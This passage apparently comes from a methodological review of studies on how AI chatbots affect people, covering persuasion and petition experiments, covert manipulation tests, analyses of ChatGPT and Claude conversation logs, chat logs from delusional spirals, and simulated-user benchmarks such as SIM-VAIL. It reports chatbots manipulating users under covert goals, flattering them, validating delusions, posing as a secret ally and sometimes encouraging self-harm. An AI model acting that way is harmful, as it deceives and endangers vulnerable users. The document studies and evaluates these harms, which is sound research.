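Even if the results of the two studies of British policy belonged on the same curve, they would not determine its shape, because different curves can leave roughly 40 per cent of the effect after one month and 14 per cent after ten. In curve A, 14 per cent of the effect is permanent and the rest has a half-life of about 18 days. In curve B, 55 per cent of the effect disappears within the first month and the rest has a half-life of about six months.

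| Months since conversation | Curve A: share kept | Curve B: share kept |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 3 | 16% | 32% |
| 10 | 14% | 14% |
| 24 | 14% | 3% |

Under curve A, a single conversation would change a person's belief slightly for life, while under curve B almost none of the change would remain after two years. A follow-up at three months could distinguish the two. Ideally, researchers would contact a different random part of the sample at each time point, since asking the same people about a policy four times could itself help them remember the conversation.

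### When the conversations continue

All these estimates describe the effect of very little exposure to persuasion. Participants in the 2026 policy experiments averaged about four conversations, but mostly on different proposals, so the AI had only one chance to change most opinions. A person who discusses politics with a chatbot every week could hear the same case many times.

The shape of the curve matters a great deal for such a person. Suppose someone has one conversation a month about the same policy, and each adds 12.9 points to whatever remains of the earlier ones. The total just after each conversation would eventually level off at

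12.9 / (1 − share kept after one month)

If people kept 40 per cent of the change after a month, the combined effect of repeated conversations would level off at about 22 points. If they kept 83 per cent, as a half-life of 3.6 months implies, it would reach about 74 points, which is impossible for anyone who starts above 26 on a 100-point scale. The effects therefore cannot simply add up at that rate. People may approach full agreement, tire of the same arguments, or start to distrust a chatbot that keeps pushing one side. Repetition could also make the change fade more slowly, as it does when people learn vocabulary.

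The UK trials involved a month of conversations, but the team measured beliefs about AI consciousness right after the last one. To learn how repetition affects how long a change in belief lasts, researchers could randomly assign people to one, four or twelve conversations about the same policy, then question all of them at the same intervals after their last conversation.

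## Whether changed attitudes predict changed behaviour

Most of the follow-ups measured opinions, which a researcher can measure with a single question. But the main worry about persuasive AI is what it might lead people to do. If the chatbots that change opinions most also change behaviour most, a questionnaire is enough to compare them. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested for this link by recording opinions and actions in the same experiments.

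### Signing a real petition

The researchers ran two preregistered experiments with British adults recruited on Prolific. Study 1 had 8,000 participants in September 2025 and Study 2 had 9,950 in March 2026. Some people took part in both, so there were 14,779 different participants. The researchers randomly assigned each participant one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, facial recognition and the treatment of mother pigs. About four in five then talked to a chatbot that tried to get them to sign the petition without revealing that aim. The others discussed something neutral, such as recycling. The average conversation took seven minutes.

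Study 1 had 15 persuasive conditions, pairing each of five AI models with three kinds of instruction. The chatbot gave facts about the petition's subject, gave facts about the organisation behind it, or followed one of 200 other persuasion prompts picked at random. Study 2 compared eight strategies. One reused Study 1's prompt for facts about the subject, which had worked best in the earlier experiments on 707 political issues by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues. Others aimed more directly at action, for example by helping people plan when and how to act or asking them to imagine regretting doing nothing. A combined strategy let the model choose among all of these.

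Participants rated their support for the petition and the organisation from 1 to 7, before and after the conversation. They could then sign the petition by entering their name and email address and agreeing to receive updates from the campaign. The researchers counted only people who completed every step. The table shows how much the persuasive conversations changed each action, compared with the neutral ones.

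| Action | Study 1 | Study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Signing the petition | +12.8 percentage points | +19.7 percentage points |
| Directing charity money to the organisation instead of elsewhere | +11.3 percentage points | +6.1 percentage points |
| Donating from one's own bonus | +£0.08 | – |
| Clicking repeatedly to raise money (up to 100 clicks) | +2.3 clicks | – |

The effect on clicking came partly from a petition about child poverty and was not significant without it. In Study 2, support for the petition rose by 0.15 standard deviations and support for the organisation by 0.18. On average, a persuasive conversation therefore changed both opinions and actions.

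### Why a ranking by opinion can pick the wrong chatbot

The conditions that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across the 15 conditions in Study 1 and 0.18 across the eight strategies in Study 2, and neither differed significantly from zero. The amount people said they had learned correlated strongly with changes in opinion (r = 0.87 in Study 1 and 0.85 in Study 2) but not with signing (−0.15 and −0.16). In Study 2, giving facts about the subject was among the best strategies for changing opinions and the worst for getting signatures. It raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for the combined strategy.

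These correlations compare conditions rather than individual people. Someone whose support rose during the conversation may well have been more likely to sign than someone whose support did not rise.

An exploratory analysis suggests why the two rankings differ. Opinions changed mostly among people who did not already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who did. In an invented example, 50 of 100 people support a petition from the start.

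| What the chatbot does | Average rise in support (1 to 7 scale) | Extra signatures from supporters | Extra signatures from others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives facts | 0.5 | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Tells moving stories | 0.3 | 13 | 2 | 15 |
| Helps people plan to act | 0.1 | 19 | 1 | 20 |

A researcher who only asked about opinions would call the factual chatbot the most influential, although the planning chatbot produces twice as many signatures. The same mistake is possible outside politics. For example, a chatbot might get a woman to send a message that ends contact with her sister without changing her opinion of her sister.

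### How much weight the missing correlation can bear

A correlation estimated from so few conditions is imprecise. With 15 conditions, a correlation of 0.05 has a 95 per cent interval from about −0.47 to 0.55. With eight conditions, a correlation of 0.18 has an interval from about −0.60 to 0.79.

Noise also pulls correlations towards zero. The measured correlation is, on average,

true correlation × √(reliability of the opinion effects × reliability of the signing effects)

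where reliability is the share of the differences between conditions (strictly, of their variance) that is real and not due to chance. For signing in Study 2, the team's test of whether the strategies differed gave a statistic of 22.4, and chance alone would give about 7. That implies a reliability of roughly 1 − 7/22.4, or 0.69. The reliability of the opinion effects is probably at least 0.72, since noisier effects would be unlikely to correlate at 0.85 with reported learning (0.85² = 0.72). At that value, even a perfect true correlation would show up as about √(0.69 × 0.72) = 0.70, which is inside the interval for Study 2. So the correlation in Study 2 can't, on its own, rule out that opinions and signatures move together.

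The comparison between factual and other prompts is better evidence because it uses thousands of people instead of eight points on a graph. In Study 2, the factual strategy raised signing by about 4 points less than the average of the other seven. About 1,000 people received the factual strategy and 7,000 received the others, so the margin of error is a little over 3 points and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. In Study 1, the factual prompt raised support for the petition nearly three times as much as the random prompts did (0.20 versus 0.07 standard deviations), yet the effects on signing were about the same, at 12 and 13 points.

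By contrast, the older *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes* (O'Keefe, 2021) found that the relative effectiveness of persuasive messages was very similar whether studies measured attitudes, intentions or behaviour. It compared effects within 317 studies of 22 ways to vary a message. The results may differ because several strategies in Study 2 came from research on how to turn good intentions into action, which made a gap between opinion and action more likely. A questionnaire may be good enough for choosing between two arguments, but less so for comparing an argument with a push to act.

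### A harder test than signing

Signing takes little effort, and the participants were being paid for their time and had just spent several minutes with a chatbot that asked them to sign. Some may have signed just to be obliging, which the control group had less reason to do, so demand effects can distort actions as well as answers. The effects on actions that required money or effort were modest. At 3 pence a click, the extra clicking raised about 7 pence per person, close to the 8 pence increase in donations.

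A stronger measure would record behaviour that requires more of participants, happens weeks later and doesn't take place in front of a researcher. The petitions make this convenient because everyone who signed agreed to receive emails from the campaign. The researchers would not need to know anyone's name, because the campaign could use a separate sign-up link for each condition and count how many people were still subscribed after two months and how many had given money or written to their member of parliament.

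Studies that count signatures and later donations should divide both by the number of people assigned to each condition, not just the number who signed. Suppose two chatbots are each tested on 100 people. A pushy one gets 40 signatures, and 6 of the signers later donate. A gentler one gets 20 signatures, and 5 of the signers later donate. Signers are more likely to donate after talking to the gentler chatbot (25 per cent against 15), but the pushy one produces more donations among everyone assigned to it (6 per cent against 5).

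### Counting manipulation and measuring its effect

Automated tests of AI systems often count what the model does rather than measure people's opinions. In their manipulation experiments, Akbulut and colleagues measured both the model's propensity to manipulate and its success in changing people, which they call efficacy. They compared people who read one-sided information cards with people who talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which was given either only a covert goal or a covert goal and instructions to manipulate.

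In the policy experiments, the team recorded petition signatures and donations. In the finance experiments, participants divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, and could then ask for a professional adviser or stake a real bonus on their choice. In the health experiments, they chose between two invented food supplements, and could ask to speak to an adviser or give up some of their bonus for a trial supply.

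A judge model searched the chatbot's replies for eight manipulative cues, including appeals to fear, false urgency and attempts to make people doubt their own memory. The team had validated the judge only on public policy, so the direct comparison of propensity and efficacy covers only that domain.

| Public policy | Cards | Covert goal only | Told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies with a manipulative cue | – | 9% | 30% |
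| Strengthened their existing view | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Switched sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Signed a petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |

The version with only a covert goal used manipulative cues less than a third as often, but it still produced about three-quarters as many extra signatures. If the number of cues were a good measure of harm, the drop in signatures should have been much larger. The cards were also one-sided, so the extra signatures reflect what a conversation adds to reading, not the full effect of a one-sided case.

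The two versions did not differ significantly in signing, but the cues may still have had an effect. The difference was 1.5 points, with a 95 per cent interval from about −2.4 to 5.5. At the top of that interval, the instruction to manipulate would have roughly doubled the chatbot's advantage over the cards.

Manipulation seems to have mattered more in the domains where the team did not count cues. In health, 55 per cent of participants who initially preferred the other supplement switched after talking to the manipulative version, compared with 41 per cent for the version with only a goal and 46 per cent for the cards. The pairwise tests in the appendix also show a smaller advantage in strengthening existing preferences (59 against 50 per cent), which the main text does not mention. But participants in health also found the manipulative version more knowledgeable, more helpful and less repetitive,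 so it may have worked better because it was less tedious to talk to, not because it frightened people or made them feel guilty.

The researchers also checked whether particular cues were correlated with changes in belief. People changed their beliefs less often in conversations where the chatbot appealed to fear or guilt, and more often in conversations where it disparaged some group or cast doubt on other sources of information. No cue was significantly related to what people did. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), Google DeepMind's announcement of the study, suggests that some tactics may be more likely to cause harmful outcomes, but calls for further research. These correlations can't show that, because the researchers didn't randomise the individual cues. A model may appeal to guilt more when a participant is already resisting, in which case guilt would be correlated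 with less belief change even if it helped to persuade people.

The count is also uncertain. On clear, expert-labelled examples, the judge was right 95 per cent of the time. On difficult cases, it matched ordinary raters' labels only 57 per cent of the time. Expert labels for a small sample agreed only weakly with the judge's (Krippendorff's alpha 0.15, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give). Such errors would make the correlations for single cues less reliable, but they are unlikely to explain a difference as large as 9 against 30 per cent. The corresponding rates in simulated conversations were 22 and 65 per cent, so the simulation put the two versions in the right order but more than doubled both rates.

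In the DeepMind results, the manipulative version raised the share of people who switched sides by 30 percentage points in finance and 18 in public policy, compared with the cards. It raised requests for a financial adviser by less than 3 points, which was not statistically significant, and petition signatures by nearly 7. Finance had the larger change in belief but not in this kind of commitment, though the comparison is imperfect because asking for an adviser and signing a petition are different acts. The share of people who staked their bonus did rise, by 10 points.

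Counts of manipulative cues are still a reasonable measure of how often a model attempts manipulation, which Akbulut and colleagues regard as wrong in itself because it bypasses a person's reasoning even when it fails. To predict effects on people from these counts, researchers would need to know what each cue does. They could have the chatbot argue the same case to every participant, add appeals to guilt for a randomly chosen half, and compare what the two halves do over the following weeks. Repeating this for each of the eight cues would take many participants, but evaluators could then weight each cue by its effect instead of counting them all equally.

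## Evidence from people who already use chatbots

The participants in these experiments talked to a chatbot because researchers paid them to. People who use one by choice, sometimes for hours a day, may use it for different purposes and respond to it differently. Researchers have studied them by analyzing AI companies' records, by reading transcripts that users donated after something went wrong, and by paying users to stop using chatbots.

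### Emotional conversations with ChatGPT

Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, combined a report on the MIT and OpenAI trial with a study of OpenAI's records. They analysed more than 3 million voice conversations with ChatGPT. Some came from a random sample of voice users and the rest from heavy users, meaning anyone who was among the 1,000 people who sent the most voice messages on at least one day of the study.

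The team used 25 classifiers, which are prompts for a language model to answer a yes-or-no question about a conversation, such as whether the user is seeking emotional support or whether the chatbot used a pet name. The team ran five broad classifiers first (loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, self-esteem and dependence), and ran the more specific ones only if a related broad one returned a yes. Nobody read the conversations, and the team kept only the classifiers' answers.

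Heavy users triggered the classifiers more often than the random sample did, in some cases more than twice as often. The researchers then examined about 6,000 heavy users who mostly spoke English. Most of them triggered most classifiers rarely or never. The classifiers fired regularly only for the top tenth, and for a few people they fired in more than half of all conversations. Since everyone in this group was a heavy voice user, the result can't be used to estimate what share of all ChatGPT users talk to it this way, but it does suggest that averages can hide large effects on a few people. If a chatbot made 1 per cent of its users 20 points lonelier on a 100-point scale and had no effect on the others, average loneliness would rise by only 0.2 points.

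The team also gave users a short survey, which 4,076 people answered. Heavy users were only slightly more likely than the random sample to call ChatGPT a friend, and few people in either group did. Among the about 400 people with both survey answers and classifier results, those who considered ChatGPT a friend triggered the classifiers more often, which is some evidence that the classifiers detect something real. The team's only other check was to test each classifier on a small set of example conversations.

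Because OpenAI can link conversations to an account, the researchers could also follow heavy users for up to three months. The share of emotional conversations stayed flat or fell for most people, but rose for a small group. It is hard to tell whether the chatbot caused the falls or the rises. People entered the heavy group on a day of unusually high use, so some of the falls would probably have happened anyway. A rise could equally have come from something else in the person's life, such as a bereavement.

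One comparison in the paper shows how misleading such records can be. In a separate set of nearly 400,000 conversations, most classifiers fired 3 to 10 times as often when people spoke to ChatGPT as when they typed. But when the trial assigned voice or text at random, the researchers found no clear evidence that voice led to more emotional conversations. They infer that people who want emotional contact choose to speak. Most analyses of company records have no matching trial that could show whether a difference like this comes from the voice feature or from the people who choose it.

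### Disempowerment in conversations with Claude

Anthropic, which makes Claude, has looked in its own records for something closer to harm. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, looking for "disempowerment". They use the term for cases where a person comes to hold false beliefs, makes moral judgments that don't reflect her own values, or acts against those values.

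A transcript seldom shows what a user went on to believe or do, so the team mostly rated each conversation's potential to disempower the user, from none to severe. A confirmed delusion counts as severe, as does a user handing over decisions in many areas of life. A small model first screened out clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model then rated the remaining 110,000. If it found moderate or severe potential, it also looked for signs that the harm had happened.

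| What the model found | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort the user's view of reality | 0.076% (about 1 in 1,300) |
| Severe vulnerability in the user, such as an acute crisis | About 1 in 300 |
| Signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% (about 1 in 2,100) |
| Signs that the user had acted against their own values | 0.018% (about 1 in 5,600) |

The overall rates are low partly because about 40 per cent of the conversations were about software, where the rate of moderate or severe potential was below 1 per cent. In conversations about relationships and lifestyle, the rate was about 8 per cent.

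In a typical case of acting against one's values, a user sent a romantic interest a message Claude had written, then later told Claude that it hadn't sounded like them and that they regretted sending it. Most people who had adopted distorted beliefs kept believing them. Sharma and colleagues think their figures for actual harm are probably a lower bound, because someone who loses a friend over such a message may never mention it to Claude.

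Besides missing some harms, the model may have flagged others that never happened. The team's main accuracy check compared the model's ratings of potential and vulnerability with a person's ratings of 50 conversations. The ratings matched exactly 74 per cent of the time and were within one level 96 per cent of the time. For signs of actual harm, the researchers adjusted their prompts until the model's output matched their own judgement on a handful of real examples. They argue that a model prone to false alarms would have produced many while they searched for those examples.

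This is reassuring, but the error could still be large. About 7,200 conversations had moderate or severe potential to distort reality, and the 0.048 per cent in the table amounts to about 720 conversations. If the model wrongly flagged an adopted belief in 5 per cent of the moderate or severe conversations that had none, nearly half of those 720 would be false alarms. The true rate could therefore be lower than the reported one as well as higher.

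To see whether the problem was growing, the researchers examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. They used these because Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations only for a limited time. The share with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025, and it rose even within personal topics.

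This could have happened because people's reasons for leaving a rating changed, even if neither Claude nor its users changed for the worse. Suppose 100 people rate conversations about their relationships, 90 because Claude misunderstood a question and 10 after it took their side too eagerly. If a better model reduces the misunderstandings to 40, the share of rated conversations in which Claude took the user's side too eagerly rises from 10 to 20 per cent, although there are still only 10 of them. The researchers list this among several possible explanations and do not claim to know the cause.

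Users gave a thumbs up to conversations with moderate or severe potential more often than to conversations in general. This fits Ibrahim and colleagues' finding that users preferred sycophantic chatbots, and it is another reason not to treat ratings as a measure of benefit.

### How rare outcomes mislead classifiers

Classifiers have particular trouble with rare outcomes such as psychotic episodes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1 in 10,000 users develops a delusion in which the chatbot plays a part. A company searches the records of a million users with a classifier that catches every real case and wrongly flags only 1 per cent of everyone else. The classifier would flag about 10,100 users, of whom only 100 would be real cases.

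| | Users | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Have such a delusion | 100 | 100 |
| Do not | 999,900 | 9,999 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,099 |

Only 1 flag in 100 is correct, even though the classifier is right about 99 per cent of users. The company also could not track changes in the true rate. If that rate doubled to 2 in 10,000, the share of users flagged would rise from 1.01 to 1.02 per cent, and a small increase in the number of people writing fantasy novels with ChatGPT could raise it by as much.

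A second check helps a lot if its errors are independent of the first check's errors. Another classifier with the same accuracy would keep the 100 real cases and only about 100 of the false ones. But both classifiers are likely to flag a conversation in which a novelist is writing a deluded narrator, so people have to read at least a sample of the flagged conversations. Companies that have promised not to read conversations need permission before doing this.

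Long conversations make false alarms more likely. If a classifier wrongly flags 1 per cent of messages as emotional, and one flag is enough to count the whole conversation, an unemotional conversation has a 10 per cent chance of being counted if it has 10 messages and a 63 per cent chance if it has 100. Heavy users tend to have long conversations, so they would look more emotional even if they weren't.

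Phang and colleagues avoided this in the company records by having the model judge each conversation as a whole. In the trial, where they had judged messages one at a time, they tested a correction by calculating how often at least one flag would appear in a fixed number of messages drawn at random from each conversation. The heaviest users' scores fell somewhat, but the overall pattern stayed the same.

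Trials avoid the problem of false flags, because researchers can interview each participant, but they have too few participants. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, a trial of 2,000 people would on average contain 0.2 cases, and the chance of seeing none at all is

0.9999<sup>2000</sup> ≈ 0.82

So a trial of this size, about as large as the longer of the two UK trials, would probably have no cases. That would not show that the chatbot is safe, because zero cases among 2,000 people is still compatible with a rate as high as 1 in 670. Researchers would need about 235,000 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that a chatbot doubles the rate from 1 to 2 in 10,000.

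Such rare outcomes still matter because so many people use chatbots. ChatGPT has about 900 million weekly users, and 1 in 10,000 of them would be 90,000 people.

### Transcripts and reports from people who came to harm

The practical way to study something this rare is to start with the people it has happened to. For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) collected the complete chat logs of 19 people who said, or whose relatives said, that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. Some responded to a public call for volunteers, and others came through the Human Line Project, a support group for such people. One user, who believed that the chatbot was sentient and that OpenAI was committing genocide, died by suicide while messaging with it.

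The logs contain 391,562 messages. The researchers read samples, listed 28 things a user or chatbot might do, and had a language model mark where each one occurred. They compared its marks with their own on 560 messages. Agreement was moderate (Cohen's kappa 0.57, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would give), but the researchers agreed with each other only slightly more (0.61), so much of the disagreement is probably due to ambiguous messages.

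Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5 per cent of their messages. Chatbots presented themselves as sentient in 21.2 per cent of theirs and showed signs of sycophancy in more than 80 per cent. When users expressed violent thoughts, chatbots encouraged them in a third of cases. The researchers confirmed 69 messages in which users expressed suicidal thoughts. Chatbots often acknowledged the user's feelings, but in a few cases they encouraged self-harm.

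These logs are the most direct evidence of what happens in such conversations, and other researchers have since built tests from similar material. But they can't be used to estimate how common delusional spirals are, because nobody knows how many users the 19 came from. The team also left out logs that didn't show delusional thinking, so its presence in all 19 is uninformative.

The logs also cannot show what caused the delusions. The study has no ordinary users for comparison, so the rate of sycophancy, above 80 per cent, might be just as high in the same chatbots' conversations with everybody else. Conversations tended to go on for much longer after the user or chatbot expressed romantic interest or affection, but Moore and colleagues point out that such messages might keep people talking or might be what people write once they are already deeply absorbed.

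A comparison group would make the logs more useful. In medicine, researchers often study rare diseases with case-control studies, which compare people who have a disease with similar people who don't. Suppose 60 of 100 people with a chatbot-related delusion had used a chatbot that remembered earlier conversations, compared with 30 of 100 equally heavy users without one. The odds ratio is

(60 / 40) / (30 / 70) = 3.5

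For a rare outcome, this is close to the ratio of the risks, so the researchers would learn that people with the memory feature had about 3.5 times the risk of people without it, but not how high either group's risk was. They still couldn't be sure that the feature caused the difference, because people who are becoming absorbed in a chatbot may be more likely to switch it on.

*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) studied a larger group in less depth, using 185 written reports that the Human Line Project had gathered through its website. Of these, 95 came from people who said they had been harmed and 90 from relatives, partners and friends. Clinicians judged that 102 of the reports described delusions, and that in 50 of those the chatbot had validated the person's beliefs. More than half of all the reports mentioned isolation, a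 third mentioned the breakdown of a relationship, and four described a death by suicide.

Both studies recruited through the same support group, so they may include some of the same cases and do not independently confirm each other. They also differ in how much information they have about what the chatbot wrote. A mother describing her son's breakdown may never have seen the chatbot's messages to him, so the true share of cases with validation could be well above half.

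Reports from relatives and friends mentioned isolation 54 percentage points more often than reports from the affected people did, and loss of insight 38 points more often. Someone in the middle of a delusion will have trouble reporting it, which is a problem for any study that relies on self-report. But relatives may also write in mainly about the worst cases, and their form asked directly whether the person had become isolated.

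ChatGPT featured in 68 per cent of the reports, which may only reflect how many people use it. Harm seemed to begin most often between April and September 2025. Morrin and colleagues note that in April OpenAI gave ChatGPT a memory across conversations and admitted that it had made GPT-4o too sycophantic, but they add that chatbot use was growing anyway. Publicity could have contributed too, because people are more likely to report a harm once they have read that others suffered it. The researchers treat the reports as an early warning and say that they cannot establish how common these harms are or what causes them.

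### Paying people to stop

Company records and donated logs both lack a comparison group of similar people who don't use chatbots. Researchers can create one by paying randomly chosen users to stop. This is also easier to defend ethically than giving people a chatbot that might harm them.

The model for such studies is *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), by Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues. They recruited 2,743 American Facebook users and asked how much they would want to be paid to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. About three in five would do it for $102 or less. The researchers paid a random subset of these users to deactivate and used the rest as a control group.

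People who deactivated Facebook gained about an hour a day. They spent more time with friends and family, but also more time watching television alone. Their well-being, an index of answers about happiness, life satisfaction, depression, anxiety and similar feelings, rose by 0.09 standard deviations. Their political views became less polarised, but their knowledge of the news fell by 0.19 standard deviations, a drawback that a study measuring only mood would have missed. Weeks after the experiment ended, they were still using Facebook less.

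More than nine in ten of the people who were paid stayed off the site. Leaving out those who did not would bias the comparison in the same way as attrition. The study instead compared everyone assigned to each group and divided the difference in outcomes by the difference in deactivation rates, as for randomised encouragement. The result is the effect on people who left because of the payment.

The figure of 0.09 doesn't cover the two in five people who wanted more than $102. They probably valued Facebook more or found it harder to give up. This gap would be serious in a study of chatbots, because researchers most want to learn about the people most attached to a companion, and those people are the least likely to give it up for $102.

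Academics working with Meta ran a much larger experiment around the 2020 US election, with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. Everyone received money to deactivate their account, some for six weeks and the rest for one. Compared with the one-week group, people who left Facebook for six weeks scored 0.06 standard deviations better on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety, and people who left Instagram scored 0.04 better. Leaving Facebook had no significant effect on overall political knowledge this time, although it seemed to lower knowledge of general news.

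Zhao and colleagues followed the same plan in an experiment where ChatGPT users gave up AI assistants for either one day or fourteen. It appears to be the longest withdrawal trial for chatbots so far. Paying both groups to take a break is sensible, because both then know what the study is about and have agreed to stop. This reduces demand effects but doesn't remove them.

If chatbots affect the average person as little as Facebook does, trials will need to be larger than the one by Zhao and colleagues, which had 625 people in total. Detecting a difference of 0.06 standard deviations with 80 per cent probability takes about 4,400 people in each group, or somewhat fewer if researchers adjust for starting scores.

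Checking that people have stopped is also harder with chatbots than with Facebook. Anyone can see whether a Facebook profile has disappeared, but a person who gives up ChatGPT can open Gemini in a private window, or use the assistant built into her search engine or email without thinking of it as AI. Researchers also can't responsibly cut off someone who relies on a chatbot during a crisis without offering other support, which would affect the result.

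### Longer than six months

None of these withdrawal experiments lasted more than six weeks, and the harms that worry clinicians may take longer to develop. Among reports to the Human Line Project that said how long the person had used the chatbot, the median was 12 months. We can't tell from this how long the trouble took to begin, but it suggests that a four-week trial could be too short as well as too small.

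Few studies have followed chatbot users for longer than six months. Folk and Dunn's survey did so for a year, but it measured loneliness and similar feelings, not psychiatric illness, and it did not randomise anything. Health records could fill part of this gap, since they can cover a whole population for decades and don't depend on volunteers. So far they seem to have produced only counts of cases. Olsen and colleagues, cited by Moore and colleagues, reviewed psychiatrists' case notes and found 38 patients for whom a chatbot may have played a harmful role. Such a count includes a case only if the patient mentions the chatbot and the psychiatrist writes it down, and the notes rarely show how many other patients used one without trouble.

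A better study would link each person's chatbot use to their later diagnoses, but AI companies hold the records of use and health services hold the diagnoses. Companies also decide what to study in their data and which results to publish. OpenAI and Anthropic have released the prompts behind their classifiers, so another company could repeat the analysis on its own users, but outsiders can't check the original results without the conversations.

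Privacy protections make long studies even harder. Sharma and colleagues could examine only single conversations, so they couldn't tell whether 700 worrying conversations came from 700 people or from 50. Phang and colleagues could link conversations by account, but knew little about the account holders, not even their gender. Both teams protected users by keeping human reviewers from reading the conversations, which also made classifier errors harder to find.

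Researchers could solve much of this by asking a large random sample of users for consent to collect their chat histories and health records for several years. An independent body would hold the data. People who agree would differ from those who refuse, but researchers could measure some of the difference because the company could report in aggregate how much each group uses its chatbot.

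## Simulated users that test how chatbots treat vulnerable people

Company records and donated logs show harm only after it has happened. Testing a chatbot beforehand on people who are losing touch with reality would be unethical, because it might agree with their delusions. Simulated users avoid this problem and let evaluators compare chatbots under the same conditions without company records.

Most of these tests use the pipeline from Steinhardt's question B, with a simulated user, a target model and a judge model. Sam Paech released an early public example, Spiral-Bench, in 2025. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) reports that Spiral-Bench scored simulated conversations on nine kinds of behaviour, which Paech had chosen ad hoc, and that every model reinforced delusions to some extent. Later teams have involved clinicians.

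### From a psychiatric profile to a score

*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) presents SIM-VAIL, a test based on the premise that a reply most people would find kind can reinforce a vulnerable person's particular problem. For example, someone with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) who asks whether the door is locked may feel better after being reassured, but then need to ask again.

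Three psychiatrists wrote 30 user profiles by combining five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, OCD and insecure attachment) with six aims, such as having a belief confirmed or getting permission for something risky. Claude Sonnet 4.5 plays the user described in one profile, with instructions to stay in character and steer the target model towards a safety failure. It may not ask outright for instructions for self-harm, violence or crime, so a bad score reflects how the target handles less obvious risks.

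In one profile, the user has paranoid psychosis and wants an ally. The simulated user has to present relatives and doctors as part of the problem and treat the chatbot as the only one it can trust. In an invented example, a man tells the chatbot he can't sleep because his neighbours' lights go on whenever he gets up. The chatbot sympathises. He then says his sister wants him to see a doctor, but she has been talking to the neighbours, and only the chatbot tells him the truth. If the chatbot thanks him for his trust and promises always to be honest with him, it has accepted the role of secret ally, although the same words would be harmless in a chat about gardening. A safer reply would take his fear seriously and encourage him to talk to the doctor.

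The conversation ends after ten turns, or sooner if the simulated user decides that the target has failed. Claude Opus 4.5 then scores the whole conversation from 1 to 10 on 39 scales, 13 of which concern mental health, such as confirming harmful beliefs or inviting dependence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores each turn separately. The team tested nine chatbots and ran every combination three times, for a total of 810 conversations (30 × 9 × 3).

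Most of the chatbots did badly. In at least 518 of the 720 conversations with eight of them, a reply scored 7 or more for concerning behaviour before the last turn. For the ninth, Claude Sonnet 4.5, this happened in two of 90 conversations. Simulated users with psychosis or mania received the worst replies, and those with OCD received the least bad. Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company, except for xAI's Grok. Mentally healthy simulated users with the same six aims received significantly safer replies, so the failures were at least partly specific to vulnerable users.

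### What the clinicians confirmed

To check the judge, the team asked 27 doctors in Britain and the United States to rate single exchanges, and collected 488 ratings of 375 exchanges. The doctors' ratings correlated with the judge's at 0.49. That looks low, but two doctors who rated the same exchange correlated with each other at only 0.41. If doctors' errors are independent, even a perfect judge could not correlate with a single doctor at more than √0.41, or 0.64. Dividing by this ceiling gives

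0.49 / 0.64 = 0.77

as an estimate of the judge's correlation with the average opinion of a large panel of doctors. The judge therefore ranks replies in roughly the order that such a panel would.

However, the check was narrower than "clinically validated" suggests. Before calculating the correlations, the team subtracted each doctor's average rating, because some doctors were stricter than others. The result therefore doesn't show whether a 7 from the judge means the same as a 7 from a doctor, and my count of 518 conversations depends on that. Ten of the doctors gave a specialty, and none of those ten was a psychiatrist. One psychiatrist, Weilnhammer, did rate 270 whole conversations and agreed well with the judge (intraclass correlation 0.73), but he had helped design the test.

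### Matched conversations and replayed ones

In *Lost in Delusion*, Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026) built 30 personas from features of 40 publicly reported cases in which a chatbot had reinforced a delusion. To separate the effect of a delusion from that of distress, they gave each persona two versions, one with a delusion and one without. Both versions start with the same messages and go through the same stages of distress, so if a chatbot treats them differently, the delusion is the likely reason.

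In each 16-turn conversation, the simulated user moves from no distress to mild and then moderate distress. In the last four turns, the user also mentions self-harm, suicidal thoughts or a wish to harm others. The researchers used three schedules: one with four turns at each stage, one with eight turns of mild distress, and one with eight turns of moderate distress.

Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 confirmed a delusion in fewer than 5 per cent of their replies. Llama-3.3-70B did so in 41 per cent, and three smaller models in 53 to 61 per cent. The smaller models also became less likely to direct the user to help. One of them, OLMo-3-7B, suggested professional or other support at least once in the last four turns of 66 per cent of conversations without a delusion, but of only 22 per cent of those with one.

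When the researchers had the models rate the distress before replying, the models recognised it about equally often in the versions with and without a delusion. Rating the distress first made them less likely to enable harm, but only when there was no delusion. Having the models check for delusions, and giving them guidance on how to respond, did reduce how often they confirmed a delusion. Simulation suits this kind of work because researchers can test a possible fix on hundreds of conversations before any patient sees it.

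DelusionEval uses the words of real people instead. Moore's team took 589 stretches of conversation, most with up to 20 messages, from chat logs it had analysed earlier. The logs came from 18 people who had experienced delusions. After each user message, the model being tested receives the conversation so far and writes its own reply, which GPT-5.1 checks for one of 16 behaviours. The conversation then continues with the original chatbot's reply, not the tested model's.

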